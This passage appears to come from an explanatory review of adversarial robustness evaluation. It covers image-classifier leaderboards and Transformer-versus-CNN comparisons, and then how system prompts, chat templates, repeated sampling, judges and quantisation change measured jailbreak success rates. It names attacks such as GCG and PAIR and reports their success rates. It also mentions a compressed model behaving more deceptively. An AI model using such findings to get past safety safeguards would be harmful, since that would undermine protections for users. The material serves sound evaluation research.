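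According to the formula, the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters and 70.69% AutoAttack accuracy, was too large for its training data. The researchers used the same compute to train a model with 79 million parameters on more images, and reached 71.59%. With more compute and 500 million training samples, they reached 73.71%. About 0.9 points of the three-point gain therefore came from dividing the same compute better between model size and data, and 2.1 points came with the additional compute.

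Scaling gives diminishing returns in adversarial robustness. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) estimates that AutoAttack accuracy grows with compute raised to the power 0.01. At that rate, ten times the compute would raise accuracy from 60% to about 61.4%. Models trained with extra data, even synthetic data, scaled much better. For language models, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites evidence that larger models are not consistently more robust.

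Bartoldson and colleagues predict that CIFAR-10 robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that reaching this level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ operations. Their record model used over 10²¹. Some of that model's errors come from invalid adversarial images. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 adversarial images it got wrong, and the researchers judged 727 invalid because the attack had made the object unrecognisable or turned it into something else. Excluding these raises its robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. The study is small, and the judges belonged to the research team, but it suggests that perturbations within a budget of 8/255 sometimes change the correct answer.

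### Current records and the sources of recent gains

In July 2026, Bunzel found that the newest models on RobustBench dated from 2024. The top entries for L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 (at 8/255) and ImageNet (at 4/255) both came from Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), who modified existing robust models instead of training new ones. They inserted an operation before the activation functions to remove small variations around each feature's average value. This raised the robust accuracy of the best CIFAR-10 model from 73.71% to 75.28% and of the best ImageNet model from 59.56% to 62.12%.

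The table follows the CIFAR-10 record among models without real extra images, starting from the leaderboard's best such entry in 2021.

| Year | AutoAttack accuracy | Network | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 64.64% | WRN-106-16 | 1 million synthetic images |
| 2023 | 70.69% | WRN-70-16 | 50 million better synthetic images |
| 2024 | 73.71% | WRN-94-16 | 500 million training samples, more compute |
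| 2024 | 75.28% | WRN-94-16 | Post-processing of the previous model |

Of the total gain of 10.6 points, about 9.1, or 85%, came with more or better data and more compute. Post-processing added 1.6 points. The share for data and compute is probably too high, because the 2021 and 2023 models also differed in other parts of the recipe, and because part of the step to 73.71% came from dividing the same compute better. A new architecture contributed little in a separate 2023 entry, which reached 71.07%, a gain of 0.4 points, even though it also trained on 50 million synthetic images.

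On ImageNet, the leaderboard no longer shows the best published results. Wang (2024) trained a very large vision transformer on DataComp-1B, a web-scale image collection, and exceeded the earlier L∞ record by 11.4 points (*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*). *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* reports 71.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, 9.4 points above the top leaderboard entry, and attributes the gain to synthetic data and larger models. Both gains are several times larger than the 2.6 points Amini and colleagues gained by changing the network after training.

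Leaderboard entries can also start from other entries' weights. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* examined the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet models in February 2025 and found that three of them built on the checkpoints of two others. A new method that starts from the strongest available checkpoint benefits from the data and compute used to train that checkpoint, so the method's effect is its improvement over the checkpoint, not its lead over a model trained from scratch.

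## Comparing architectures trained by different recipes

Different network architectures are usually trained with different recipes, so a test of the finished models compares the architectures and the recipes at once. A recipe includes the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule, the number of epochs and the data augmentation (random alterations of the training images). The best-documented attempt to separate the two effects came out of a dispute that began in 2021 over whether vision Transformers resist attack better than convolutional networks.

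A convolutional network slides small filters over the image, so its early layers combine only neighbouring pixels. A vision Transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and uses self-attention, which lets each patch draw information from every other patch.

### The claims of 2021

Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, attacked published ImageNet models and concluded that ViTs are more robust. With an L∞ budget of 0.001, ViT-S/16 kept 48.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 13.2% for a ResNet-50. None of the models was adversarially trained, and at a budget of 0.01 none scored above 0.1%. A budget of 0.001 is about a quarter of one step on the 0–255 scale, so rounding would erase the perturbation if the altered image were saved as an ordinary file.

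The models differed in size and training as well as architecture. They had between 2 million and 304 million parameters, and ViT-S/16 was about twice the size of the ResNet-50. The main ViTs were pre-trained on 14 million images, while most of the convolutional networks were trained only on the standard ImageNet set of about 1.3 million. Each model's designers also used their own training recipe.

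Two convolutional networks pre-trained on 100 million and 940 million images scored only 6.5% and 8.1%, so extra data alone does not explain the ViTs' lead. The training recipe is a more likely explanation. ViT-B/16 scored 39.8%, but the same architecture scored 59.8% after training with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. Not all Transformers did well. Swin-S, which limits self-attention to local windows, scored 7.9%, less than the ResNet-50.

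Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) controlled the data better in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* by comparing ViTs and ResNets pre-trained on the same image collections. They attacked the models using PGD with a perturbation budget of 1 on the 0–255 scale. With 1.3 million training images, ViT-B/16 kept 14.3% accuracy and a ResNet-101 kept 2.0%. With 12.8 million images the two were nearly level (10.3% and 10.5%), and with 300 million the ResNet was ahead (8.1% against 5.4%). Bhojanapalli and colleagues concluded that both families are equally vulnerable to PGD. Their evidence in favor of Transformers came mainly from corrupted and unusual images, on which ViTs did better after large-scale pre-training.

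The models they compared still differed in size (86 million parameters for ViT-B/16 and 45 million for ResNet-101) and came from two teams with different training recipes. The attack was also weak, because it took eight steps of one-eighth of the budget each and could reach the edge of the budget only if every step pointed the same way. The ranking of architectures also depended on the type of attack. Among models pre-trained on 12.8 million images, the largest ResNet beat ViT-L/32 under the one-step fast gradient sign method (47.2% against 41.6%) but lost under PGD (13.9% against 24.7%). The survey *Adventures of Trustworthy Vision-Language Models* (2023) adds that most such comparisons use attacks designed for convolutional networks.

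### Matching size and epochs

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, chose a closely matched pair. ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters and DeiT-S, a ViT designed to train without extra data, has about 22 million. They trained both for 100 epochs on ImageNet alone and reached almost the same clean accuracy, 76.9% and 76.8%. Each network otherwise kept most of its usual recipe. ResNet-50 used SGD without strong augmentation, while DeiT-S used AdamW and three strong augmentations:

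- RandAugment, which applies random distortions;
- MixUp, which blends two images and their labels;
- CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another.

Without adversarial training, DeiT-S had 22.1% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 0.001, compared with 17.8% for the other network. This lead was much smaller than the one Shao and colleagues had measured. Both networks fell to 0% at 4/255, the standard ImageNet budget for comparison with other work.

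Bai and colleagues then trained both networks adversarially with a perturbation budget of 4/255 and a single attack step per update. The table shows their accuracy at the same budget.

| Network | Activation | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77% | 32.26% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38% | 40.27% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50% | 40.32% | 35.50% |

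With their usual activation functions, DeiT-S leads ResNet-50 by nine points under AutoAttack. ResNet-50 normally uses ReLU, whose slope jumps at zero. Bai and colleagues, citing earlier work, say this jump weakens adversarial training. Transformers normally use GELU, a smooth alternative. Replacing ReLU with GELU in ResNet-50 removed the whole gap, even though the network still had no self-attention.

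The 0.01-point difference is well within sampling error, which is about 0.4 points with 50,000 test images. The result also covers only one pair of small networks, but it is strong evidence that self-attention did not cause the nine-point gap. Bai and colleagues describe the change as adopting the Transformer's training recipe, but an activation function is arguably part of the architecture. Their experiment isolates the effect of this one component, which either family can use.

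ResNet-50's adversarial training collapsed with AdamW and became unstable with strong augmentation. A later review, *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025), incorrectly credits both with closing the adversarial gap.

### Where matching recipes closed the gap and where it did not

In another comparison, augmentation did explain the gap between architectures. Bai and colleagues tested ordinarily trained networks against an attack that pastes four textured patches over at most 10% of the image. DeiT-S had 47.7% accuracy under this attack, compared with 19.7% for ResNet-50. Adding CutMix to ResNet-50's training raised its accuracy to 49.1%, and adding both CutMix and RandAugment raised it to 52.4%, above DeiT-S. CutMix probably helps because it trains the network on partly covered objects.

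ResNet-50's 52.4% is its best score from seven combinations of augmentations, whereas DeiT-S was trained only with its default three. With those same three, ResNet-50 scored 48.6%, nearly the same as DeiT-S.

Bai and colleagues got a different result when they applied the same approach to out-of-distribution images, which differ from the training images but have not been altered by an adversary. They used ImageNet-A (difficult natural photographs), ImageNet-C (corruptions such as noise and blur) and Stylized-ImageNet (images with altered textures). The table gives an error score for ImageNet-C, so lower is better.

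| Network and recipe | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C error | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, usual recipe | 3.2% | 57.9 | 8.3% |
| ResNet-50, DeiT-S recipe | 4.5% | 55.6 | 8.2% |
| ResNet-50, best recipe found | 6.3% | 52.3 | 10.8% |
| DeiT-S | 12.2% | 48.0 | 13.0% |

The best recipe closed between a third and just over half of the gap to DeiT-S, depending on the test. DeiT-S also stayed ahead after 300 epochs, even against a ResNet-101 with similar clean accuracy and twice as many parameters. Matching recipes can therefore show that an architecture's lead does not come from training alone.

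Training architectures with the same recipe cannot show which part of an architecture is responsible for a difference in robustness. Bai and colleagues credited self-attention-like designs, partly because adding Transformer blocks to a small ResNet helped. In *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022) trained every network with one 300-epoch DeiT recipe and changed the ResNet piece by piece, cutting the input into patches, enlarging the filters and removing some activation and normalisation layers. The resulting network beat DeiT-S without self-attention, both on Stylized-ImageNet (18.6% accuracy against 16.2%) and narrowly on ImageNet-C (an error of 42.3 against 42.8). The advantage came from the architecture, as Bai and colleagues had found, but a convolutional network could have it too.

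### One shared recipe or the best recipe for each

A training recipe tuned for one architecture can work badly for another. When Bai and colleagues first trained DeiT-S adversarially under the default setup, its accuracy under five-step PGD was only about 4%. They attributed this to the combination of strong augmentation and adversarial perturbations, which made the training images too hard to learn. Increasing the augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs raised accuracy to about 44%. From the first result alone, they could have wrongly reported that Transformers cannot learn robustness.

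They also tried exchanging the recipes. The table shows accuracy under 100-step PGD.

| Network | ResNet-50 recipe | DeiT-S recipe |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | 32.26% | Collapsed with AdamW, unstable with strong augmentation |
| ResNet-50 with GELU | 40.27% | Not reported |
| DeiT-S | 31.9% | 40.32%, with gradual augmentation |

Under the ResNet recipe, ResNet-50 with GELU leads DeiT-S by eight points. Under the DeiT recipe, DeiT-S does better because the standard ResNet-50 fails to train properly. When each network has a recipe that suits it, they tie. Researchers who trained both networks with only one of the shared recipes would have found a clear winner, but which network won would have depended on the recipe.

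In *RobustART*, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) applied shared settings on a larger scale, to 49 ordinarily trained architectures. They used 100 epochs and light augmentation, but had to use AdamW for Transformers, which can fail to train with SGD. Their conclusions were the reverse of Bai's, with Transformers more robust to adversarial attacks and convolutional networks more robust to natural corruptions.

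The shared settings probably explain part of the second finding. ViT-B/16 reached only 66.7% clean accuracy with them, compared with 75.1% under a recipe designed for ViTs. The adversarial finding depends on the perturbation budget, since DeiT beat ResNeXt, a convolutional network, at 0.5/255 but lost to it at 2/255. The scoring may also have favoured Transformers. One ViT's robustness score (75.8%) is higher than its clean accuracy (74.7%), so the score must exclude images the model misclassified even without perturbation, which favours models with low clean accuracy.

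Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, argue that convolutional networks and transformers should each be compared at their best. They object that Bai and colleagues shortened DeiT's training and removed some of its regularisation, which lowered its performance. Using standard recipes and more recent convolutional networks, they found no clear winner, though they tested distribution shifts and calibration, not adversarial attacks. They also question matching models by parameter count, because two versions of ViT-L have about 305 million parameters each but one needs four times as much computation per image.

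Shao and colleagues similarly defend using individually tuned models by arguing that a common setting could favour some architectures. But developers usually tune published models for clean accuracy, so a model at its best on ordinary images may be far from its best under attack, as the 20-point gain from sharpness-aware minimisation shows.

The two designs support different claims. Using a shared recipe isolates the effect of the architecture, but only under that recipe, so it cannot show that one architecture is better in general. Comparing each architecture under its own best recipe helps someone who has to choose a model, provided that the researchers tuned both for robust accuracy with similar effort, since unequal tuning is a confounder. Training each architecture under several recipes, including its own, gives evidence for both claims, and if one architecture leads under all of them,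 the training is unlikely to explain the lead.

### Later comparisons on ImageNet

*When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) developed a training recipe for ViTs and compared them with convolutional networks of similar size under default settings. The ViTs reached 38.61% robust accuracy on ImageNet, against 38.14% for the best RobustBench entry at the time. This lead of half a point is weak evidence about architecture because the other networks did not receive equivalent tuning.

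The most informative later test comes from Singh and colleagues, who trained networks of comparable size with the same sequence of recipes, including ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows design choices from Transformers. They also built versions with a convolutional stem, in which a few small convolutional layers replace the step that cuts the image into patches. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy at 4/255, and each row adds one change to the row above.

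| Recipe | ConvNeXt-T | ViT-S | ConvNeXt-T, conv. stem | ViT-S, conv. stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random initial weights, light augmentation, 50 epochs | 37.1% | 31.8% | 37.6% | 34.4% |
| Start from an ordinarily trained model | 41.6% | 39.1% | 42.2% | 44.3% |
| Heavy augmentation | 46.5% | 39.2% | 47.5% | 44.0% |
| 300 epochs | 48.6% | 44.0% | 49.5% | 48.1% |

Each row is a fair comparison in that its networks share a training recipe, yet the gap between the standard networks ranges from 2.5 to 7.3 points across rows. With convolutional stems, the ViT leads in the second row and trails in the others. The recipe adds 11 to 14 points to each network, more than any gap between the architectures.

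Singh and colleagues also tested a network with the ViT's layout but convolutions in place of self-attention. With the standard stem, it stayed within 0.7 points of the ViT at every stage and finished at 44.2%, against the ViT's 44.0%. With the convolutional stem, the ViT finished 2.2 points ahead, so the effect of self-attention may depend on the rest of the design.

The final ranking also depends on the threat model. ConvNeXt with a convolutional stem leads the equivalent ViT by 1.4 points for L∞, the norm used in training, but the ViT leads by 2.0 points for L2 and 2.2 for L1. With 5,000 test images and no reported repeat runs for these comparisons, gaps this small are weak evidence.

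Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, are more favourable to Transformers. They tested 55 ImageNet models and report that adversarial training works much better on Transformers, with Swin exceeding 60% robust accuracy at 4/255. However, their adversarially trained convolutional networks include four older ResNets as well as three ConvNeXts, and the ResNets lower the results for the family as a whole. They also criticise RobustART's shared settings for producing weak models.

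Starting weights can matter more than architecture. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) ranks combinations of architecture, pre-training and loss after five epochs of robust fine-tuning. ConvNeXt-T with the TRADES loss ranks first when it starts from adversarially pre-trained weights and 48th from ordinary ImageNet weights.

Evidence up to late 2026 does not show that self-attention by itself makes a network more robust to adversarial attacks. Modern convolutional networks match or slightly beat ViTs of similar size under L∞ attacks when both are trained with good recipes. The question remains open for the largest models, because their sizes and recipes still differ. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, ConvNeXt-L scores 60.1% under AutoAttack and ViT-B/16 scores 49.7%, but ConvNeXt-L has 198 million parameters and ViT-B/16 has 87 million.

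## Prompt formatting and other conditions in language model tests

Software transforms an adversary's message before it reaches a language model's first layer, just as it transforms an image before it reaches an image classifier. The most studied attack is the jailbreak, an input that makes a model break its developer's rules, for example by answering a harmful request it would normally refuse. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, so a lower figure means a safer model. The rate depends on how they set up the model and how they judge whether an answer is harmful, since there is no correct label to check against.

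### From a message to a verdict

| Condition | What it does | What can differ between tests |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Gives the model instructions before the conversation starts | Absent, the developer's default, or a custom text |
| Chat template | Marks which text comes from the user and which from the model | The developer's version or a software library's version |
| Tokeniser | Splits text into tokens, the word pieces that the model reads | Treatment of spaces and control tokens |
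| Numerical precision | Sets how many bits store each weight | 16, 8 or 4 bits |
| Sampling settings | Choose each next token from the model's probabilities | Always the likeliest token (greedy decoding), or a random draw |
| Output length | Limits the answer | A fixed number of tokens or the full answer |
| Judge | Decides whether the answer counts as harmful | A list of refusal phrases, a classifier, another language model or a person |

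Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) point out in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* that a model's safety behaviour is closely tied to its chat template, because developers train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests in that format. They add that papers often leave out the sampling settings. Even at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove randomness, two versions of GPT-4 gave different answers to the same input.

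The limit on output length can raise or lower the measured attack success rate. A model may begin to comply and then return to a safe answer, so a short limit can lead to an attack being counted as successful when the full answer would show otherwise. A short limit can also cut off an answer before its harmful part, so that a successful attack is missed.

### One attack on one model

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ran the GCG attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and varied only details that papers rarely report. GCG automatically searches for a string of text that, when added to a request, makes the model comply. They used 100 harmful requests and counted a request as broken if the attack succeeded at any step of the search.

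| Chat template | Filter on the attack's tokens | Weights | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face library default | Strict | 16-bit | 85% |
| Meta's recommended version | Standard | 16-bit | 78% |
| Meta's recommended version | Strict | 16-bit | 77% |
| Meta's recommended version | Non-ASCII characters allowed | 16-bit | 73% |
| Meta's recommended version | Strict | 8-bit | 71% |
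| No system prompt | Strict | 16-bit | 47% |

A careful researcher might choose any of the six setups. The five with a system prompt have success rates from 71% to 85%, and removing the system prompt lowers the rate to 47%. Beyer and colleagues describe the 8-bit model's success rate as 14% lower, but that comparison also changes the chat template. With the same template and filter, the difference is six percentage points.

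With 100 requests, two independent tests can easily differ by 12 points by chance. These tests used the same requests, which reduces the noise, but the smaller gaps in the table are still weak evidence. The 30-point effect of the system prompt is too large to be due to chance.

The adversary in these tests can only type text. Typing cannot produce some token sequences, because they contain control tokens or because the tokeniser would merge the characters differently. An attack that uses them violates its own threat model, as the attack on the CERN classifier did when it changed the padding zeros. Beyer and colleagues found that widely used attack code often fails to exclude such sequences. Here, their stricter filter changed the result by only one point.

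Omitting a whitespace token had a much larger effect on an older model, Llama-2-7B, which starts every answer with one. When the attack code included the token, GCG succeeded on 91% of 100 requests after 250 steps. Without it, the rate was 63%. The code runs either way, and the token disappears when software converts the output back to text, so a reader of the transcripts would not notice the error. As with a budget on the wrong scale, the error makes the model look more robust than it is.

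### Budgets without an ε

For images, an L∞ budget of 8/255 sets a common limit on the adversary. Text has no equivalent, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a request, while adding a paragraph may leave it intact. Beyer and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on how to define the difficulty of breaking a language model. In practice, researchers rank models by how often a set of existing attacks succeeds, or by how long the attacks take. These rankings describe robustness to those attacks, and few researchers try to measure the worst case over all possible inputs.

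Papers limit or report the adversary's effort in several ways:

- the number of attempts at each request;
- the number of queries to the model;
- compute, measured in processor time, arithmetic operations or money;
- limits on the text, such as a ban on control tokens or a cap on perplexity, which measures how improbable a text looks to a language model.

These measures can rank attacks differently. With its default settings, GCG needs 256,000 forward passes and 500 backward passes per request, but only one final answer from the target. It also needs the model's weights. PAIR, an attack in which a second language model rewrites the request, needs up to 60 answers from the target and 60 from the attacking model. At 500 tokens per answer, this is about 60,000 forward passes, plus the judge's compute. PAIR therefore takes less compute, while GCG sends far fewer queries that a provider could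 notice.

Default settings can also distort a comparison. Beyer and colleagues found that GCG reaches high success rates in far fewer steps than the default, so papers that run all the default steps make it look less efficient than it is. Reporting the success rate at only one budget hides this, just as reporting results at only one ε hides the shape of a robustness curve.

### One attempt or many

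Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity. Their analogy is a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. A larger sample would make both numbers more precise, but the comparison would still be meaningless.

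Their main example is a published comparison on Llama 2 13B, in which Generation Exploitation scored 89% and GCG scored 31%. The researchers who ran the comparison sampled one answer per request for GCG. For Generation Exploitation, their own method, they sampled 392 answers per request, eight under each of 49 sampling settings, and a scoring model picked the one to judge. The 89% therefore estimates the chance that at least one of many answers is harmful, while the 31% estimates the chance that a single answer is.

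If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 2%, the chance that at least one of K = 50 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. With p = 1% and K = 392, it is 98%. These figures are higher than p only because the same attack is tried on the same model many times.

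The formula applies to one request, so it does not work on an average over many requests. Suppose a test has 100 requests and an average success rate of 2% per attempt. If every request has a 2% chance of success, about 64 of them will succeed within 50 attempts. If two requests always succeed and the others never do, the success rate after 50 attempts is still 2%.

Published figures show how inaccurate the formula can be. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material the model processes, such as a web page or an email.

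| Attempts | Measured success rate | Formula, starting from 4.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

The formula's estimate is close at ten attempts but far too high at 100, probably because almost every attempt fails in some test scenarios. Evaluators have to run all 100 attempts to measure the rate at 100.

Chouldechova and colleagues found the same dependence on individual requests when they sampled Llama 2 repeatedly under each of the 49 settings. The success rate for one answer stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, where sampling is most random. The rate for the best of 49 answers rose with temperature, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one. Most of the added vulnerability that the original study attributed to certain sampling settings came from counting the best of many answers.

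Repeating a request without any jailbreak is a strong baseline. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods and sampled 50 answers to each from Llama 2 7B at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as harmful. In the earlier comparison, the best method scored 88% on the same model with about 50 attempts, and most scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap is not reliable, but a new attack that gets many attempts should beat plain repetition.

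Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, a model that never gives a harmful answer will appear to fail on about 40% of requests after 50 attempts at each. Randomised image defences raise the same problem when evaluators stop at the first misclassification.

Even with a fixed number of answers, tests can combine the scores in different ways. Angell and colleagues sampled ten answers per input and gave each a harm score from 0 to 1. They used the mean to measure the jailbreak's strength and the maximum to measure its success. If one answer scores 0.9 and nine score 0, the strength is 0.09 and the success is 0.9.

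### What counts as harm

In image tests, an attack succeeds when the model gives the wrong label. For language models, someone has to decide which answers are harmful, and many papers do not say how. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Five papers developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the decision to the judge scoring the answers.

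They then ran eight automated judges from this literature on the same 1,040 answers, which came from GCG attacks on two models with 520 requests for each. One of the researchers also labelled every answer by hand. The success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the judge. The table shows the human labels and the results from the two judges that disagreed most about the models.

| Judge | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
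|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

Llama-3 could rank as the more robust model under the HarmBench classifier but the less robust one under OpenAI Moderation. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of Llama-3's 26 harmful answers, mostly fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation flagged many of Llama-3's refusals, apparently because they mentioned bombs or weapons.

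The evidence for a reversal is weaker on one side, because after correction for multiple tests the difference under OpenAI Moderation remained significant but the one under the HarmBench classifier did not. The human labels come from a single person, and Wan and colleagues treat them as a reference point, not as the truth. All eight judges, however, rated a second attack, which changes the model's internal processing to suppress refusals, as far more successful than GCG, with a gap that ranged from 58 to 91 points depending on the judge.

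The success rate also depends on the score at which an answer counts as harmful. Using one judge that scored answers from 1 to 5, Wan and colleagues found a success rate of 4.6% when they counted scores of 3 and above as harmful, and 1.3% when they counted only 5, a common convention.

Judges can also favour particular models or attacks. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on more than five million answers and found biases of up to 25% for individual attacks and 24% between models. Even four models derived from Mistral 7B showed clear differences. Using the same judge for every model therefore doesn't make a comparison fair.

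Chouldechova and colleagues explain why with a formula. If a judge recognises a share TPR of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share FPR of the harmless ones, the expected reported rate is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where α is the true success rate. In their example, two models both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. For the first model, it recognises 76% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones, so the reported rate is 46%. For the second, it recognises 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the reported rate is 60%. The models are equally safe, but a reader would see a 14-point difference.

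The requests used in a test may not be harmful. One of the 160 requests in the comparison of 17 jailbreaks asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged only one of the ten requests about political activities to be a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. The models answered between 31% and 52% of the 160 requests without any attack, partly because of the choice of requests. The 83% for repeated sampling also partly reflects this choice.

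Together, these choices can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. Beyer and colleagues measured 91% for GCG on Llama-2-7B, while Wan and colleagues measured 4.2% for the same attack and model using human labels. Beyer and colleagues judged an answer at every step of the search, while Wan and colleagues judged one answer per request. The requests and judges also differed, and the attack settings may have too, so it is unclear how much each condition contributed.

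### Small sets of requests

Most public sets of harmful requests contain between 100 and 500 items, and some papers test only 40 or 50 of them. Beyer and colleagues calculate that 75 successes in 150 requests give a 95% confidence interval from 41.7% to 58.3%. Two attacks with measured rates of 45% and 55% on 150 requests each could therefore be equally effective. The interval accounts only for the choice of requests, not for the randomness of the answers or any of the conditions described above.

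Beyer and colleagues also re-examined OpenAI's claim that its o1 model both refused more harmful requests and answered more harmless ones than competing models. They used a published chart to estimate the counts for o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two public test sets. On harmful requests, o1 refused 274 of 313 and Claude 247, a clear difference. On harmless requests that sound dangerous, o1 answered 232 of 250 and Claude 222, a difference that chance could easily produce. The public data therefore supported the claim only for harmful requests. They still consider the overall finding sound, because OpenAI also tested on larger internal sets.

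### System prompts that have nothing to do with safety

Beyer and colleagues compared models with and without a system prompt. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, tested whether system prompt content unrelated to safety matters. They used three attacks to create jailbreak inputs for seven models under the default setup. They then sent the same inputs to the same models with system prompts that gave the model one of five personalities, such as conscientious or extraverted.

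The LAA attack succeeded on 2% of requests to Llama-2-7B by default and on 58% when the system prompt gave the model a conscientious personality. But the AutoDAN attack succeeded on 54% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B by default and on only 2% under one of the personalities. Without a jailbreak, the models refused every harmful request under all the system prompts, so a test with only plain requests would have missed the effect.

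In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality gave a higher rate than the default. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if the six setups were ranked at random, the default would fail to come first in about 17 or 18 cases. However, the attackers had prepared their inputs for the default, which should have given it an advantage. The size of the largest shifts is stronger evidence than the count.

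No personality was safe or unsafe in general. The conscientious personality raised the attack success rate on Llama-2-7B by 56 points under LAA, by 4 points under PAIR and not at all under AutoDAN. In one test, 15 role descriptions that users share online changed the success rate by between −10 and +50 points from a default of 14%.

A system prompt can also improve safety. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt than with no system prompt. By contrast, removing the system prompt from Llama-3.1 lowered the attack success rate. A paper that says only that it "used a system prompt" therefore omits the prompt's content, which can affect the results.

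### Numerical precision

Quantisation stores a model's weights in fewer bits so that it can run on cheaper hardware. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) compared a 16-bit version of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with three compressed versions, using 300 prompts per test and another language model as the judge. AWQ is a compression method designed to protect the most important weights.

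| Version | Complied with unsafe requests | Behaved deceptively | Succeeded on ordinary user requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 14.7% | 42.7% | 66.0% |
| 8-bit | 13.3% | 47.0% | 62.7% |
| AWQ | 11.0% | 45.3% | 62.3% |
| 4-bit | 19.0% | 53.7% | 57.7% |

The 4-bit version complied with unsafe requests 4.3 points more often, but with 300 prompts that gap could be chance. The 11-point rise in deceptive behaviour is better supported. Two of the compressed versions complied slightly less often than the original. This fits the observation in *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) that compression can either weaken or strengthen refusals.

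In a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, compliance with unsafe requests rose from 56.7% to 77.6% in the 4-bit version. However, 42% of that version's answers were repetitive and incoherent, compared with 3% at 16 bits. The judge was again scoring answers unlike those it was designed for, and it probably counted some of this gibberish as compliance, so the increase overstates the loss of safety.

A result for the 16-bit weights that a developer publishes may not apply to the 4-bit version that people run on their own computers. If a paper compresses one model but not another, the compression confounds the comparison between them.

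### Safety training that resembles the test

Developers often train models on jailbreak attempts, much like adversarial training for images. If the training prompts resemble the test prompts, the model may learn to recognise the test prompts. The attack success rate then falls without an equal gain in robustness to new attacks.

The problem extends to the answers that attacks aim for. Many attacks try to make the model begin with a fixed phrase, and nearly all the phrases in the standard test sets start with "Sure, here". Beyer and colleagues measured how likely several models were to begin this way when answering a harmless request for a blog post. Several models with extra safety training were extremely unlikely to do so, probably because they had learned to avoid the phrase itself. An attack that aims for this phrase will often fail on these models even if a differently worded answer would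 be easy to obtain. As with gradient masking, the reason for the failure is unrelated to the model's safety.

R2D2, a model trained against GCG, also resisted other attacks that aim for the same phrases as GCG, but it remained vulnerable to PAIR, which mostly does not rely on them. A test that used only GCG and similar attacks would have overstated R2D2's robustness.

The same question applies to commercial models. Google DeepMind (2025) trained Gemini on prompt injections from its automated red-teaming tool and reported a lower attack success rate afterwards. This is a sensible way to improve a model, but if the test attacks come from the same tool, the figure measures robustness to that tool's attacks more than to an outside attacker's, even if the test examples are new.

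### Conditions in system cards

Developers of leading models publish system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks and now disclose many of the conditions above. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes the setup for each test.

| Test | Stated conditions |
|---|---|
| Malicious coding requests | 61 prompts, ten runs each, with the coding product's system prompt and without extra safeguards |
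| Malicious computer use | 112 tasks without extra safeguards |
| Election-related requests | Once without a system prompt and once in the claude.ai product |
| Prompt injection | The public version, with an older model answering some blocked requests |

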